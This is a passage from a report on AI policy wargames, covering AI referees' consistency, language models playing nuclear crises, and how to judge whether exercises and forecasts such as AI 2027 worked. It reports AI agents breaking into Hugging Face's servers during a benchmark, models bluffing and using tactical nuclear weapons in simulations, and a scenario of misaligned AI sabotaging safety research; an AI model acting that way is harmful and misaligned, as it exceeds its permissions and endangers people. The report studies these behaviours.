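| Semi-rigid | Target 9, but 1 subtracted, because the lost sales outweigh both arguments in favour | 10 | 55% | Success |
| Free | Target 12, from the referee's own view of Dutch and Japanese politics | 12 | 45% | Failure |
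| Estimative | Four people say 20, 40, 60 and 70 percent, so the median is 50 and the target 11 | 11 | 50% | Failure |

The same request with the same roll succeeds under two methods and fails under the other two. Under the estimative method, the move would have succeeded if the person who said 40 percent had said 50, because the median would have been 55 percent and the target 10.

Mouat, whose guide to matrix games describes the estimative method, recommends it for high-level policy games. It suits them because no single person's theory of politics decides every outcome. But it takes longer than one person's ruling, and it is awkward for secret moves such as a theft, because the people at the table have to hear about the move to estimate its chance of success. A separate panel can rule on secret moves.

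### How often do AI referees change their minds?

Organisers have begun to use AI models as referees, and Epstein tested how much their rulings depend on the method. The experiment, published in October 2026, reused an exercise based on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, the regulator and the investigators, followed fixed scripts for six turns of a month each. Epstein had different referees rule again on all 378 actions from nine games. The die rolls stayed the same, so any change in an outcome came from the referee.

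Two models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruled on all the actions under semi-rigid and free methods. About six weeks later they did so again. This table gives the share of outcomes that changed:

| Referee | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

In a game of 42 actions, that means one to three changed outcomes under semi-rigid rules and about six under free rules. Changing the target for a roll reverses the result only if the roll falls between the old target and the new one. So a referee that changes 15 percent of outcomes must have moved its estimates of the chance of success by roughly 15 percentage points on average, for example from 50 to 65 percent.

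A referee's rulings will naturally vary less when they start from a number in a rulebook than when they start from nothing, as Epstein expected, so the useful result is the size of the difference. Copying the rulebook doesn't fully explain the models' consistency. Under semi-rigid rules, Opus was more consistent than Gemini, though it kept the rulebook's target in only 16 percent of its rulings and Gemini kept it in 93 percent.

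Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than the models' own inconsistency would. Under free rules, the swap changed 17.5 percent of outcomes, compared with about 14.7 percent from inconsistency alone. Under semi-rigid rules, the figures were 7.7 and 4.4 percent. Nine games are too few to confirm even this small difference. Someone buying an AI-refereed exercise should first ask how much freedom the model has in deciding outcomes, and then which model it is.

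#### The panel and the pass total

Epstein also tried a panel of four models from different developers and used the median of their estimates as the ruling. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279, so it must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures.

An organiser who checked for bias by comparing the totals would have found almost none. But in a game about AI, it matters a great deal whether the successful action was a safety treaty or the theft of a model.

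Mouat advises recording the spread of the panel's estimates. In this experiment, though, rulings on which the four models disagreed widely were no more likely to differ from the rulebook than those on which they nearly agreed. The models could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. People might use that option more, so a human panel is still worth asking.

#### Which conclusions survived

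The original exercise had four published findings, and Epstein counted how many rulings each one depended on. The finding that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games in every referee's first run, and in eight of the nine in one repeat. The finding that the next generation of agents resumed their predecessors' work depended on only 15. This happened in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number changed every time a model ruled again.

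Four findings are too few to establish a general law, but the count is easy to make and most exercises could publish it. Organisers can also use it to decide where to spend their time, applying semi-rigid rules to ordinary moves and calling a panel for the few moves the ending depends on.

#### Stable rulings can still be wrong

The experiment measured how much rulings varied, but it can't show which were right, because nobody knows what the actions would really have achieved. No human referees ruled on the same actions, although Epstein plans to have two wargamers judge 40 of them without seeing the models' answers.

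The rigid rule gives the same answer every time, but it uses the odds given by the player who wants the move to succeed. A player who claims a 90 percent chance gets a target of 3, however absurd the plan. A free referee can reject that claim, and may be more accurate but less consistent.

The evidence also comes from only one exercise, with scripted players and two main referees. Epstein founded the consultancy that built the exercise and could profit if more people adopt these methods. The paper discloses this and reports a failed prediction about the panel, which is reassuring. Someone else should still repeat the test on a different game, ideally a live one, where an early ruling changes what the players try next and small differences could grow.

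### AI systems as players

Models can also act as players. The AI Futures Project planned this for its online game, and military organisations are trying it. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a tournament between service members and AI and a conference on the subject at the US Naval War College. Most published research on AI players concerns war and nuclear weapons rather than a race to AGI, but it examines whether models behave like the people they stand in for, which any organiser needs to know.

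*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put five language models in charge of simulated nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback.

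*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Developers have since replaced all of these models several times, so the studies are now mainly useful as history.

#### Twenty-one nuclear crises

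In February 2026, a larger study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, both models first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. They picked the action from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

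The models bluffed, and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. When threatened, models escalated more often than they complied. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

Claude won all of its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75 percent of those with a deadline. These percentages come from very few games. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, so it must have won six of eight with a deadline and none of four without one. The results are still a warning to scenario designers that adding a deadline may change who wins as much as changing the player does.

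#### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results when they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. They tried three versions:

1. The players set their own goals. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.
2. Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
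3. Red received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that the escalation comes from the objectives a game sets rather than from the models' dispositions. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had proposed a different cause in a 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, an online security magazine. They think models learn to escalate from training text that is full of coercion and deterrence but has much less about how to calm a crisis.

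League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs of each version can't settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, because their players had no assigned goals at first and could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. Four versions would separate these differences:

| | Players choose from a menu | Players write their own moves |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit objective | Version A | Version B |
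| No assigned objective | Version C | Version D |

If nuclear use is high in A and B but low in C and D, the objective is probably responsible. If it is high in A and C but low in B and D, the menu is probably responsible. High use in all four versions would fit Panda and Reddie's explanation better. The same models should play every version, because Payne's models may have been more aggressive than League and Dawson's.

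In a game about an AI race, telling the model that plays China to "reach AGI first" may cause it to choose theft and sabotage, which the organisers may then report as a finding about China. They should also run the game without that instruction.

### The case for cheap runs and the case for a safety case

Answering League and Dawson's question takes many games. Suppose the true rate of nuclear use is 50 percent in one version and 70 percent in another. Researchers would need about 90 runs of each version, or 360 for all four, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising took almost four years to run 43 games.

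Only AI players make such numbers practical, which is the strongest reason to use them. Games with human players are also hard to control, because people differ in background and mood, and because a game encourages them to act when real leaders might wait. League and Dawson say that most of the supposedly scientific wargames they reviewed lacked adequate statistics and control runs. They also expect governments to use AI in security decisions, so they want to use wargames to learn how AI behaves under stress.

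Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would not let the results anywhere near a decision yet. Matlin argues that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that outsiders can check. The objection is that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the game world. Matlin lists five ways for this to go wrong, each of which could easily occur in a game about AI policy:

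| Failure mode | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A ministry that already wants a chip ban runs a game and cites the result as independent support |
| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can explain why the AI referee ruled that the treaty would collapse |
| Role collapse | The models playing Beijing, Washington and a start-up all begin to reason like the same policy analyst |
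| Escalation through adjudication | The referee rules that a naval patrol led to shooting, although no player chose to shoot |
| Failure of strategic imagination | The players make only familiar moves, so the plan never faces an opponent who does something new |

Human games have most of these problems too. Officials can use a room of experts to legitimize a decision they have already made, and facilitators don't always explain their rulings. Applying the same standard to human games would rule out many that governments use now. A stricter standard for AI is still partly justified, because 1,000 runs and a percentage are easier to mistake for a measurement than a four-hour session with a dozen people.

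More runs also can't make models resemble people. In their essay for War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data on language models, not on the human behaviour that drives conflict. Cohen (2026) goes further in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, arguing that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not be enough, because people are so weird.

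Even a thousand runs in one language can give a stable result without showing how much it depends on that language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on whether to strike a defenceless opponent. When an English prompt told one model to reason in Japanese, the share of its answers recommending a launch fell from 93 to 37 percent. Five other models recommended a launch nearly every time in any language.

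Cheap runs are therefore most informative when researchers vary details that shouldn't affect the results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) does this by repeating its scenarios with the answers in random order and adding sentences that change the framing.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Matlin thinks wargames are a proper way to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions, and League and Dawson want to test much the same thing. They disagree about what else the games can be used for. A reasonable rule is to take ideas from AI players but not frequencies. If a model playing a company finds a loophole in a draft treaty, a lawyer can check it against the text, but if models break the treaty in 70 percent of runs, nobody can check whether governments would do the same. That figure should stay out of a ministry's briefing unless the people who produced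 it can provide something like the safety case Matlin wants.

### What a referee should record

A referee should record enough for someone else to reconstruct each ruling and disagree with it. For the request to the Netherlands and Japan, under semi-rigid rules, the entry might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Move | Ask both countries to stop servicing chip-making machines in China |
| Player's odds | 60 percent |
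| Player's reasons | Both are allies; both fear Chinese military AI; against, their companies would lose sales |
| Target and adjustment | Target 9, 1 subtracted from the roll |
| Resulting chance | 55 percent |
| Referee's reason | The lost sales outweigh the arguments in favour |
| Main assumption | Washington offers no compensation |
| Roll and result | 10, success |

Of these entries, referees are most likely to skip the assumption. A 2004 study of wargames by CNA, an American research organisation, called the resulting problem the "hand wave", in which events break the game's own rules because the umpires haven't kept track of their assumptions. If a player offers the Dutch compensation two turns later, the referee needs to know that the earlier ruling assumed there was none. The players' reasons belong in the record because Downes-Martin considers them a more valuable product of a game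 than the decisions. A notetaker can write most of this down while the referee talks.

The resulting chance of success needs its own line because targets and adjustments are misleading on their own. On one action in Epstein's experiment, one model set a target of 17 and added 9 to the roll, while another set 11 and added 3. Both require a roll of at least 8, although the first looks much harsher.

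For an AI referee, the organisers should also record the exact version of the model, its settings, the software used to run it, and the full instructions. Epstein recommends this but didn't record the version identifiers or settings, so an exact repeat may be impossible. Organisers should note refusals as well. In Epstein's pilot, a model twice declined to rule on an action that its developer's safeguards had linked to biological risk. The main experiment had no refusals, but a game about engineered pandemics should have a person ready to take over as referee.

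The record should also include at least one repeat run, with the share of rulings that changed, and a sample of rulings that a person has checked. Two human referees can take a similar test by independently setting targets for the same ten moves, with the differences reported in the after-action report.

The report on a game should state how many rulings each of its conclusions depends on. If China's theft of a model decided the game, and the theft succeeded by one point on one roll, readers need to know that. A second referee should also review that ruling first.

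## Judging whether an exercise worked

A good record lets an outsider reconstruct how a game ended, but the game's funder wants to know whether it worked. "Worked" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. For example, players can learn a great deal from a scenario that never comes true, and people may not read a scenario even if it is accurate.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Evidence that organisers often have |
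|---|---|---|
| Did the players learn? | A test some weeks later, with a comparison group that didn't play | Players say they learned a lot |
| Would the result recur? | New runs with different facilitators and players | The same team saw it several times |
| Did the scenario match events? | A list of predictions made in advance and graded by an outsider | A few striking hits |
| Did a decision improve? | The plan before and after, and a reason to credit the exercise | Senior people attended |

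Epstein quotes a working group of military analysts who suggested that the opposite of a valid game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". On that view, an exercise that everyone enjoyed can do more harm than one that obviously failed, because the client will act on its findings.

### Did the players learn?

Intelligence Rising's organisers collect more evidence on whether an exercise worked than most game organisers do. According to CSER, they survey players before and after a session, observe them during play and add the facilitator's assessment. They also changed the game partly to make it easier to evaluate.

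No results on whether players learn anything from the game appear to have been published. CSER says on its page that they will follow "shortly". The *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) of Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, lists a paper in preparation on how the game affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. In February 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described the evaluations of participants as forthcoming. The charity lists impact evaluation among its main risks and proposes to bring in outside evaluators.

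Studies that do report results can be tiny. *AgentBnB* (2025) tried a language-model-supported cybersecurity exercise on four graduate-level volunteers, two of whom had no cybersecurity experience. Each played alone for about an hour, then filled in a questionnaire that included questions about what they had learned. This is a sensible way to find confusing instructions, but it can't show learning because nobody tested the volunteers beforehand or compared them with people who had spent the hour reading.

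#### Experiments on scenario planning

Researchers have run controlled experiments on scenario planning in general. In 1993 the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker reported several in which business students gave ranges for uncertain quantities. Working with scenarios generally widened their ranges. This usually helps, because most people's ranges are too narrow, but a range can also become too wide to be useful.

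Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) compared management students who used scenario planning with others who used conventional planning tools. The scenario group made better decisions by the study's measure and showed less *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are presented as losses instead of gains. But the participants were students working on a classroom case, so nobody could find out how their decisions would have turned out.

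Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked expert practitioners to judge long-range investments before and after using scenarios. Their confidence didn't rise or fall overall. They judged an investment more favourably after a scenario in which it was useful, and less favourably after one in which it wasn't. Experts who had worked through several scenarios also tended to prefer more flexible options.

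This result should worry anyone who runs only one crisis exercise. Officials who spend two hours on a rogue AI may come out in favour of whatever would have stopped it, and an organiser could easily mistake this for learning. Running a second scenario in which the same measure is useless would be a simple check.

#### When a vivid story misleads

CSER gives three purposes for Intelligence Rising, and the first is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. A game that leaves players more worried has achieved that purpose, though they may be no better at judging the risk.

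The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades testing experts' predictions, found that imagining scenarios can make those predictions worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts to think through detailed ways a country's future might unfold. They then gave higher probabilities to many of the outcomes, and the total exceeded 100 percent. The open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters, were the most susceptible, probably because they could easily imagine how each story might come true.

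An organiser can test in five minutes whether a game has inflated players' probability estimates by making outcomes more vivid. Suppose the facilitator lists four outcomes of an AI race that don't overlap and leave nothing out, and asks for the probability of each before and after the game. A player answers 35, 30, 20 and 15 percent before the game and 45, 40, 30 and 15 percent afterwards. The game has made three outcomes more vivid, and the total has risen from 100 to 130, so at least one of the new numbers must be too high. The facilitator should point this out, ask the player to bring the total back to 100, and compare the revised answers with the first set.

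### Designing a trial

A convincing study of learning needs a comparison group. Without one, an improvement could come from that week's news, from taking the same test twice, or from players guessing what the organisers hope to hear. The best comparison is another session of the same length, in which people hear the same facts about AI and discuss them without playing. The organisers should assign people to the two sessions at random, because those who volunteer for a game probably differ from those who would rather hear a talk.

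The test should ask players to respond to a new scenario, because questions about the original game would mostly test memory. For example, three months after a game about a cyberattack of unknown origin, each person could write a one-page response to an unexplained failure of the banking system. Graders who don't know who played would check whether each person explained what evidence the government needs before it blames another state, who has the authority to act, and what happens if the first explanation is wrong.

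#### How many games it takes

An effect of half a standard deviation is fairly large, and means that the average player would do better than 69 percent of the comparison group. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual standard of statistical significance, the organisers need about 64 people in each group.

That figure assumes everyone's score is independent, which is false for people who played together, because a brilliant player or a confused briefing affects everyone in the game. If scores within a game have a correlation of r, and each game has m players, the required number of people grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 12 players and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. The study then needs 64 × 2.1 ≈ 134 people per group, or 12 games per group.

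The requirement changes a good deal with the assumptions. This table assumes that the comparison sessions are the same size as the games.

| Effect to detect | Players per game | Correlation within a game | People per group | Games per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 12 | 0.1 | 134 | 12 |
| Half a standard deviation | 8 | 0.1 | 109 | 14 |
| Half a standard deviation | 12 | 0.3 | 275 | 23 |
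| A quarter of a standard deviation | 12 | 0.1 | About 530 | 45 |

Smaller games need fewer people in total but more sessions, so the most practical design depends on whether players or facilitators are harder to find. Testing everyone beforehand also reduces the number of games needed. If scores before and after the session have a correlation of 0.6, the first test accounts for 0.6², or 36 percent, of the variation in the second, and about eight 12-player games per group would be enough. Organisers should add a game or two to allow for people who never return the final test.

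Technology Strategy Roleplay recorded 19 games in the 18 months to April 2024 and assumes an average of eight players per game. At that pace, 14 games and 14 comparison sessions would take a little over two years. That is too much for one small charity to do alone, but several organisations could share a test and pool their results. If only one exercise is possible, the organisers should use the test to improve the next session and not report it as evidence that the method works. With one game and one comparison session, they can't separate the effect of playing from other differences between the two sessions.

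#### What experienced designers agree on

Because trials are so demanding, most advice on design comes from experience. Wallace, Bollfrass and colleagues (2024) gathered this advice systematically in *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises*. They used a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. The study, published in a safety journal in 2025, had three rounds and involved 16 researchers and practitioners. They named 40 features of discussion-based exercises in the first round and had reached consensus on 29 by the end.

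The experts agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and a good debriefing are critical, but that an exercise can achieve its aims without being highly realistic or using formal decision-making tools. Organizers with a small budget can therefore leave out the mock news broadcasts and keep half an hour at the end for the debriefing.

They disagreed about how much say the sponsor should have, how actively facilitators should take part, and how far to hold players accountable for their actions. The right answers probably depend on the purpose of the exercise. In an exercise that evaluates a crisis team, someone has to hold the players to a standard, but a game meant to produce new ideas will suffer if players fear a bad mark.

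Wallace and colleagues chose the Delphi method partly because good design is hard to test experimentally. Their list therefore rests on the opinions of 16 experts and is best treated as a set of sensible defaults. People who run exercises professionally see whether participants were engaged and whether the client came back, but they rarely see whether players handled a real crisis better two years later. If they all share a mistaken belief about debriefings, it will appear as consensus in a Delphi study. A trial could begin with the debriefing, by giving half the groups a long one and half a short one.

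### Would the result recur?

Suppose a game is run four times and players ask for China's help every time, as they did against the rogue AI in RAND's exercises. That result doesn't show that players nearly always ask, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 100 percent. If only 40 percent of all possible groups would ask for help, four groups in a row would still do so 0.4⁴ = 2.6 percent of the time, just above the 2.5 percent cutoff for the usual 95 percent confidence interval.

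| Runs, all with the same result | Lowest true rate compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 43 | 92% |

Four runs can therefore show that a response is common, but not that it is nearly universal. Even showing that it is common requires that the runs are independent and that the organisers decided beforehand which result to count.

#### Runs that resemble each other

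Runs by the same facilitator are not independent. The facilitator gives the same briefing in the same tone, finds the same moves plausible, and remembers what made the last session interesting. If an invasion of Taiwan made for a gripping final hour in March, the facilitator may unintentionally hint at one in April. Organisers also tend to recruit players from the same circles and adjust the scenario between runs, as RAND did.

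The formula for players within a game also works for games run by the same facilitator. Suppose three facilitators run 43 games, about 14 each, and the correlation between games run by the same person is 0.2. The factor is then about 1 + 13.3 × 0.2 = 3.7, so the 43 games contain about as much information as 12 independent ones. If all 12 had gone the same way, the lowest rate compatible with the results would be 74 percent instead of 92.

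Further games by the same three facilitators would add very little. However many they ran, the games would provide no more information than 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 independent games. A fourth facilitator would raise that limit to 20. The 0.2 is an invented correlation between games run by the same facilitator, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for an AI game. The three senior facilitators of Intelligence Rising had also exchanged lessons for years, which makes their games more alike than this calculation assumes.

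#### Results found afterwards

Analysts who look through their notes for patterns will find some by chance. Suppose they run an exercise four times and could report any of 30 different results, each with a 50 percent chance of appearing in any run. If nothing connects the runs, a particular result has a 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent, chance of appearing in all four, so analysts should expect about two such results. If the results are also independent of each other, the chance of at least one is 86 percent.

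The remedy is to write down a few predictions before the first run and report any other findings separately. Epstein did this in the experiment on AI referees, and so could report that one prediction had failed. Unplanned discoveries are often the most interesting part of a game, but researchers should test them in a new set of runs before anyone relies on them.

Epstein also recommends showing, before any run, that players could reach more than one outcome. In Intelligence Rising, no team ever delayed deploying its AI over an imminent safety concern. Before treating that as a finding about people, the designers could play through a game in which one team does delay, to check whether that team can still win. If it can't, the result will recur in every run because of the rules.

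#### A better repeat

A useful repeat of an exercise changes a factor that might have produced the result. Epstein draws here on *generalisability theory*, a branch of psychological testing that divides the variation in scores among sources such as the examiner, the day and the question. In a game, the main sources of variation are the facilitator, the kind of player and the version of the scenario.

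Eight runs are enough for a first look at two of them. Two facilitators who learned the game only from its rulebook each run it twice with officials and twice with AI researchers:

| | Officials | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator A | 2 runs | 2 runs |
| Facilitator B | 2 runs | 2 runs |

If players sign a treaty in all four of facilitator A's runs and none of facilitator B's, the facilitator is the likely cause. If the officials always sign and the researchers never do, the client learns something about officials. If all eight groups sign, the result is better supported than if the game's inventor had run all eight sessions.

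### Did the scenario match events?

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is the best-known success. Written before ChatGPT existed, it described AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far*, written by another forecaster in early 2025, lists and grades 35 predictions from the first three years. This table gives the grades by year, with new totals because the printed ones leave out two predictions.

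| Year | Predictions | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

This is an impressive record for a story that its author never meant as a list of predictions. The share of its claims graded fully right fell from 78 percent for the first year to 44 percent for the third. The grader's impression was that Kokotajlo predicted technology better than its effects on society, and somewhat underestimated AI's abilities.

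The grades are rough. One person assigned them in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several after talking to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*. The prediction that "the hype is building" counts as much as a figure for the largest training run. The grader rated a prediction that the hype would fade in 2024 among the least accurate, but one reader thought it completely right.

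Graders can also disagree when they accept the same facts. The AI Futures Project lists sweeping controls on AI chip exports among the things the 2021 scenario got right. *Introducing AI 2027* lists them among the scenario's few errors, because the controls came in late 2022 rather than in mid-2024 as predicted. Whether the prediction was correct depends on whether the date counts as part of it.

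The scenario's last two years still need a published grading of this kind. They are a harder test than the earlier years, because a forecaster in 2021 had much less evidence about 2026 than about 2022.

#### AI 2027 so far

In February 2026 the authors of *AI 2027* graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the story, so that 100 percent means exactly on pace. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65 percent, with most of the qualitative predictions on track. These are some of the individual results:

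| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Averaging the 15 quantitative predictions individually gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The authors averaged categories instead because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider less central. That choice is reasonable, but it affects the forecast people take from the grade. In the story, the rapid takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. It would begin in December 2027 at 65 percent of the story's pace, and in May 2027 at 84 percent. The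 authors' newer forecasting model, which allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, moves the 65 percent date to mid-2028. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own median dates for the full automation of coding were later still.

A forecast can get two different grades on the same measure, depending on which trajectory is used for comparison. On METR's time horizon measure, AI was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

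The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was low because, after publishing the story, the authors lowered their estimate of the speed-up as of early 2025. By the end of the year, AI had only reached the level they had originally assumed for the start. In a later reply to readers, the AI Futures Project called the grade "arguably" too harsh. Its forecasters calculated that by November 2026 this measure was five months ahead of the story.

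*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), an independent count from April 2026, gave quite different results again. It followed 53 predictions and rated 27 of them (51 percent) as confirmed, ahead or on track, and only four as behind. The other 22 were "emerging" or not yet testable. Excluding them raises the success rate to 87 percent (27 of 31), so both supporters and critics of the scenario can cite accurate figures.

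The published gradings stop in the spring of 2026, before most of the story's dramatic events. The story sets the most important tests in 2027, such as whether misaligned AI sabotages safety research and whether governments take control.

#### Compared with what?

A hit rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next year, has graded 69 predictions since 2018. It lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is 57 percent if partial hits count as half. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario scores 67 percent on the same basis. He was predicting up to three years ahead, which is harder, but some of his predictions were easier than any a careful reviewer would publish, so the two percentages don't show which forecaster is better.

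A fairer comparison uses forecasts on the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the 2025 survey whose one-year forecasts turned out fairly well. The survey's organisers designed it partly to track the kind of future *AI 2027* describes. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by about half. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about the coding test but came much closer on revenue. That is modest evidence that its authors understood something about the business that other informed people had missed.

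A scenario's grade depends as much on the target it set as on the forecaster, and the same AI revenue boom has run ahead of one scenario and behind another. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue had moved further ahead of *AI 2027* since February. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the race to superintelligence, and finds AI revenue well behind its sketch of about $100 billion a year. Other graders could usefully copy the scorecard's practice of marking AGI by 2027 as "open", with 18 months left, and not counting a favourable headline as a win.

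#### Is accuracy a fair test?

Accuracy in this sense is the wrong test for a set of scenarios. RAND's eight futures exclude one another, so at least seven will turn out wrong even if the work was excellent. Sarma and colleagues define success as "being positioned to respond effectively across a range of futures", which a planner can achieve with scenarios that never happen. It is better to ask whether events stayed within the range the scenarios covered, and whether the parameters on the axes were the ones that mattered.

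A single detailed story with dates deserves a stricter test, because its authors chose the numbers and readers will plan around them. *AI 2027* also made its claims concrete enough to test this way. But it described only the path its authors thought most likely, and events could easily depart from that path without showing that the reasoning was bad. A grader should therefore check the causal steps separately from the dates. If AI automates research in 2029 and the other events follow as described, the story will have given safety planners nearly everything they needed from it despite getting the year wrong.

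A scenario's errors matter if they would have spoiled a decision. Suppose a chip buyer read the 2021 scenario and planned to finish stockpiling by early 2024, before the export controls the scenario predicted. The actual controls came more than a year before that deadline. The scenario made a larger error about when AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy, predicting 2025 when it happened in late 2022, but hardly anyone's plans depended on that date. A grader who knows what a scenario was for can weight its predictions accordingly, which is another reason for authors to name the decisions they hope to inform.

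Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A similar problem arises when authors grade their own work. The AI Futures Project reassuringly led with 65 percent rather than the more flattering 75 or 84, but an outsider should do the grading when a funder's next decision depends on it.

### Did a decision improve?

Sponsors usually care most about this question, which is the hardest of the four to answer. Technology Strategy Roleplay hopes in the long run to equip decision-makers to make "good decisions". The achievements in its accounts are mostly games, partnerships and people, including an estimated 150 participants from 11 clients. Attendance matters because people have to play a game to learn from it, but the accounts don't mention any decision that a client changed.

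An example from cybersecurity shows why it is hard to trace policy changes to an exercise. In June 1997, during an American military exercise called Eligible Receiver, government hackers posing as an enemy broke into Defense Department networks. In February 1998, teenagers broke into military computers in a real attack that officials at first suspected came from Iraq. That December, the department set up a joint task force to defend its networks. The exercise very probably contributed to that decision, but anyone judging its effect has to consider what officials would have done after the real attack if the exercise had never taken place.

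An organiser can make this easier by collecting evidence before the exercise. Each official writes down what the ministry plans to do about, say, a stolen AI model, and how likely the ministry is to change that plan within six months. After six months, someone who didn't run the exercise asks what changed and why, and looks for the first document that mentions the change. The exercise gets no credit if the change already appears in a draft from before it took place. The case for crediting the exercise is stronger if the document uses an argument first raised there. The interviewer should ask about all influences on the plan before mentioning the exercise, because people who liked it will overstate its influence.

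An exercise can change a plan without improving it. After *Robot Insurgency*, a ministry could spend its whole budget on switches for shutting down robots and neglect ordinary hackers. To check whether the new plan is better, the organiser can remove the dates from both plans and ask outside experts which they would rather have in several different crises, including some nothing like the game. If five experts each chose by tossing a coin, the chance that all five would pick the new plan is 1 in 32.

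Even a clear preference for the revised plan doesn't show that the exercise was needed, because most plans improve when senior people spend two hours on them. To check, a ministry with two response plans could run an exercise on one and have a similar group spend the same time editing the other. If the edited plan improves just as much, the ministry can skip the exercise next time.

With enough organisations, an exercise can be tested in a randomised trial. Organisers who can't serve everyone at once could draw lots to decide who gets the exercise this year and who waits until next year, then count how many in each group fix a known weakness within six months. If 20 percent would do so anyway and the exercise raises that to 50 percent, the trial needs about 39 organisations in each group to detect the difference. There are easily enough hospitals, banks and city governments for a trial of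 this size, but not enough national security councils willing to take part.

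## Staffing and scheduling a scenario group

Repeat runs, outside graders and follow-up interviews take staff time, and no AI safety organisation has much reason to pay for work that mostly helps the others. Marie Davidsen Buhl of the research organisation Rethink Priorities therefore proposed a scenario analysis group that would serve everyone working on catastrophic risks from AI.

### The Rethink Priorities proposal

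The group would analyse scenarios and run simple simulation exercises. For each analysis, staff would take one important scenario, work out how safety organisations should respond, and ask those organisations what they would actually do. After several scenarios, staff could see which gaps keep recurring, such as an unanswered research question, and recommend ways to fill them. Each exercise would involve one organisation's staff or the leaders of several organisations. The exercises would supply material for the scenarios, test how leaders work under pressure, and help teams learn to trust each other.

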